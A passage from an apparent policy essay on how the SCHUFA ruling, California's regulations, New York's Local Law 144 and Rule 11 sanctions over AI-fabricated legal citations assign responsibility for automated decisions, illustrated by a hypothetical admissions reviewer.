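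The word "solely" seems to let an organisation easily avoid the rule by having an employee approve every output. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated a score for how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a lender refused her application. When she asked SCHUFA about its data and calculation, it gave her the score and a general explanation, but kept the details secret and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

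The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman could have been left without an explanation from either company. The lender could not explain a calculation it had not made, and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it because it had not refused the loan.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company can comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make a decision that counts as automated under the GDPR. An overseer might have training, authority and a working override, yet still defer to the score in nearly every case.

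The court did not say how strongly a decision must draw on a score for the rule to apply. In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. But if Unica rejects 99 per cent of the applicants whose scores are below the threshold, she may be deferring to the software, or she may have read every file and agreed. Planted errors could help distinguish these cases, because a careful reader would overturn more of the wrong scores than of the others.

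California's privacy regulator chose a definition that concentrates on the reviewer. Under its regulations, which took effect in January 2026, a business uses automated decision-making technology if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. It does not count as doing so if a person is sufficiently involved. That person must

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision,
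- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information, and
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

Businesses that use the technology for important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or education, must meet the main requirements by 1 January 2027. These include telling people beforehand and, with some exceptions, letting them opt out.

The two tests can classify the same decision differently. A loan officer might understand a credit score, read the whole file and be free to disagree, yet still follow the score almost every time. In California, his work would probably count as human involvement. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the score could still be an automated decision because it largely determines the outcome. An earlier draft of the Californian rules was closer to the European approach, since it also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's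 decision. The regulator later removed that part.

California's definition is clearer about what the reviewer has to do, and it rules out an employee who merely clicks "approve". But a reviewer can know how to interpret a score without knowing whether the system treats similar people alike. Without a fairness monitor, Unica could meet all three conditions and still be unable to see the problem with Alexa's score.

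### Publishing audit results in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on public disclosure of audit results. Since July 2023, employers in the city may use certain automated tools for hiring and promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The summary must show how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, or gives them an above-average score, and compare each group's rate with the highest group's rate. It must also cover combinations of sex and ethnicity, such as Hispanic women. Employers must notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

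The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a result showing that the tool selects women half as often as men and keep using it, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The law therefore depends on candidates, journalists or regulators to read the results and respond.

In 2024, a team led by Lucas Wright reported that student investigators had searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit summaries and 13 notices to candidates. So fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had posted an audit that the students could find.

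The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools. Others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs, because the city's rules apply only if the output replaces human judgement or carries more weight than any other factor. An employer can avoid publishing an audit by concluding that its recruiters don't rely on the output that heavily. Outsiders can't see how recruiters use it, so the researchers could not tell whether an employer that published no audit had broken the law. They called this "null compliance".

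The city could have investigated, but it mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. Three-quarters of the test calls that the comptroller's auditors made to the city's helpline did not reach the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

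Rejected applicants are badly placed to complain, because they may not know that an employer used a tool, let alone that it should have published an audit. So few employers published audit results that the law has not been a proper test of whether publishing them improves hiring. A fairer test would require every employer above a certain size to state whether it uses such a tool and explain any exemption it claims.

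### Lawyers who signed without checking

American courts have long held lawyers responsible for the documents they sign. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a federal civil case certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. The rule does not mention AI, but it applies to AI-written text in a filing.

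In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a claim against an airline, and the tool invented several court decisions. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without checking them. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the invented cases after the court questioned them. He did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools, as long as they made sure their filings were accurate.

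In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a 2025 case in Wyoming, the judge divided the blame among three lawyers for a filing in which eight of the nine cited decisions did not exist. One lawyer had written the filing with AI, and the judge fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. His two colleagues had not used the AI, but they had let him add their signatures without reading the filing and could easily have discovered the problem. The judge fined them $1,000 each.

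The duty to check citations is fair because a lawyer can look one up in a legal database within minutes, without relying on the AI that produced it. The lawyer can also refuse to sign. Being busy is a weak excuse for skipping the check.

Unica has no database of correct scores, so if the university punished her for every unfair score she signed, it would apply the lawyers' penalty without the conditions that justify it. She might respond by rejecting scores at random or keeping records that make her look careful, and neither would help Alexa.

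The standard of a reasonable inquiry suits Unica better because it depends on what she can do. She can read the files and ask for a test of the software, and if there is a monitor, she can also look into its flags. She should not have to vouch for what the monitor missed. The monitor is limited in the same way as a program that confirms a cited case exists but doesn't check whether the case supports the lawyer's argument. The lawyer can read the decision to find out, but Unica cannot examine the software.

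The university could ask each person to sign a statement about what they were able to check. Unica would confirm that she had read Alexa's file and considered any warning. An engineer would confirm which version of the software the monitor had tested and for how long, and a manager would confirm that Unica had enough time for the work. If Alexa challenged her rejection, each of them could then answer for what they had signed.
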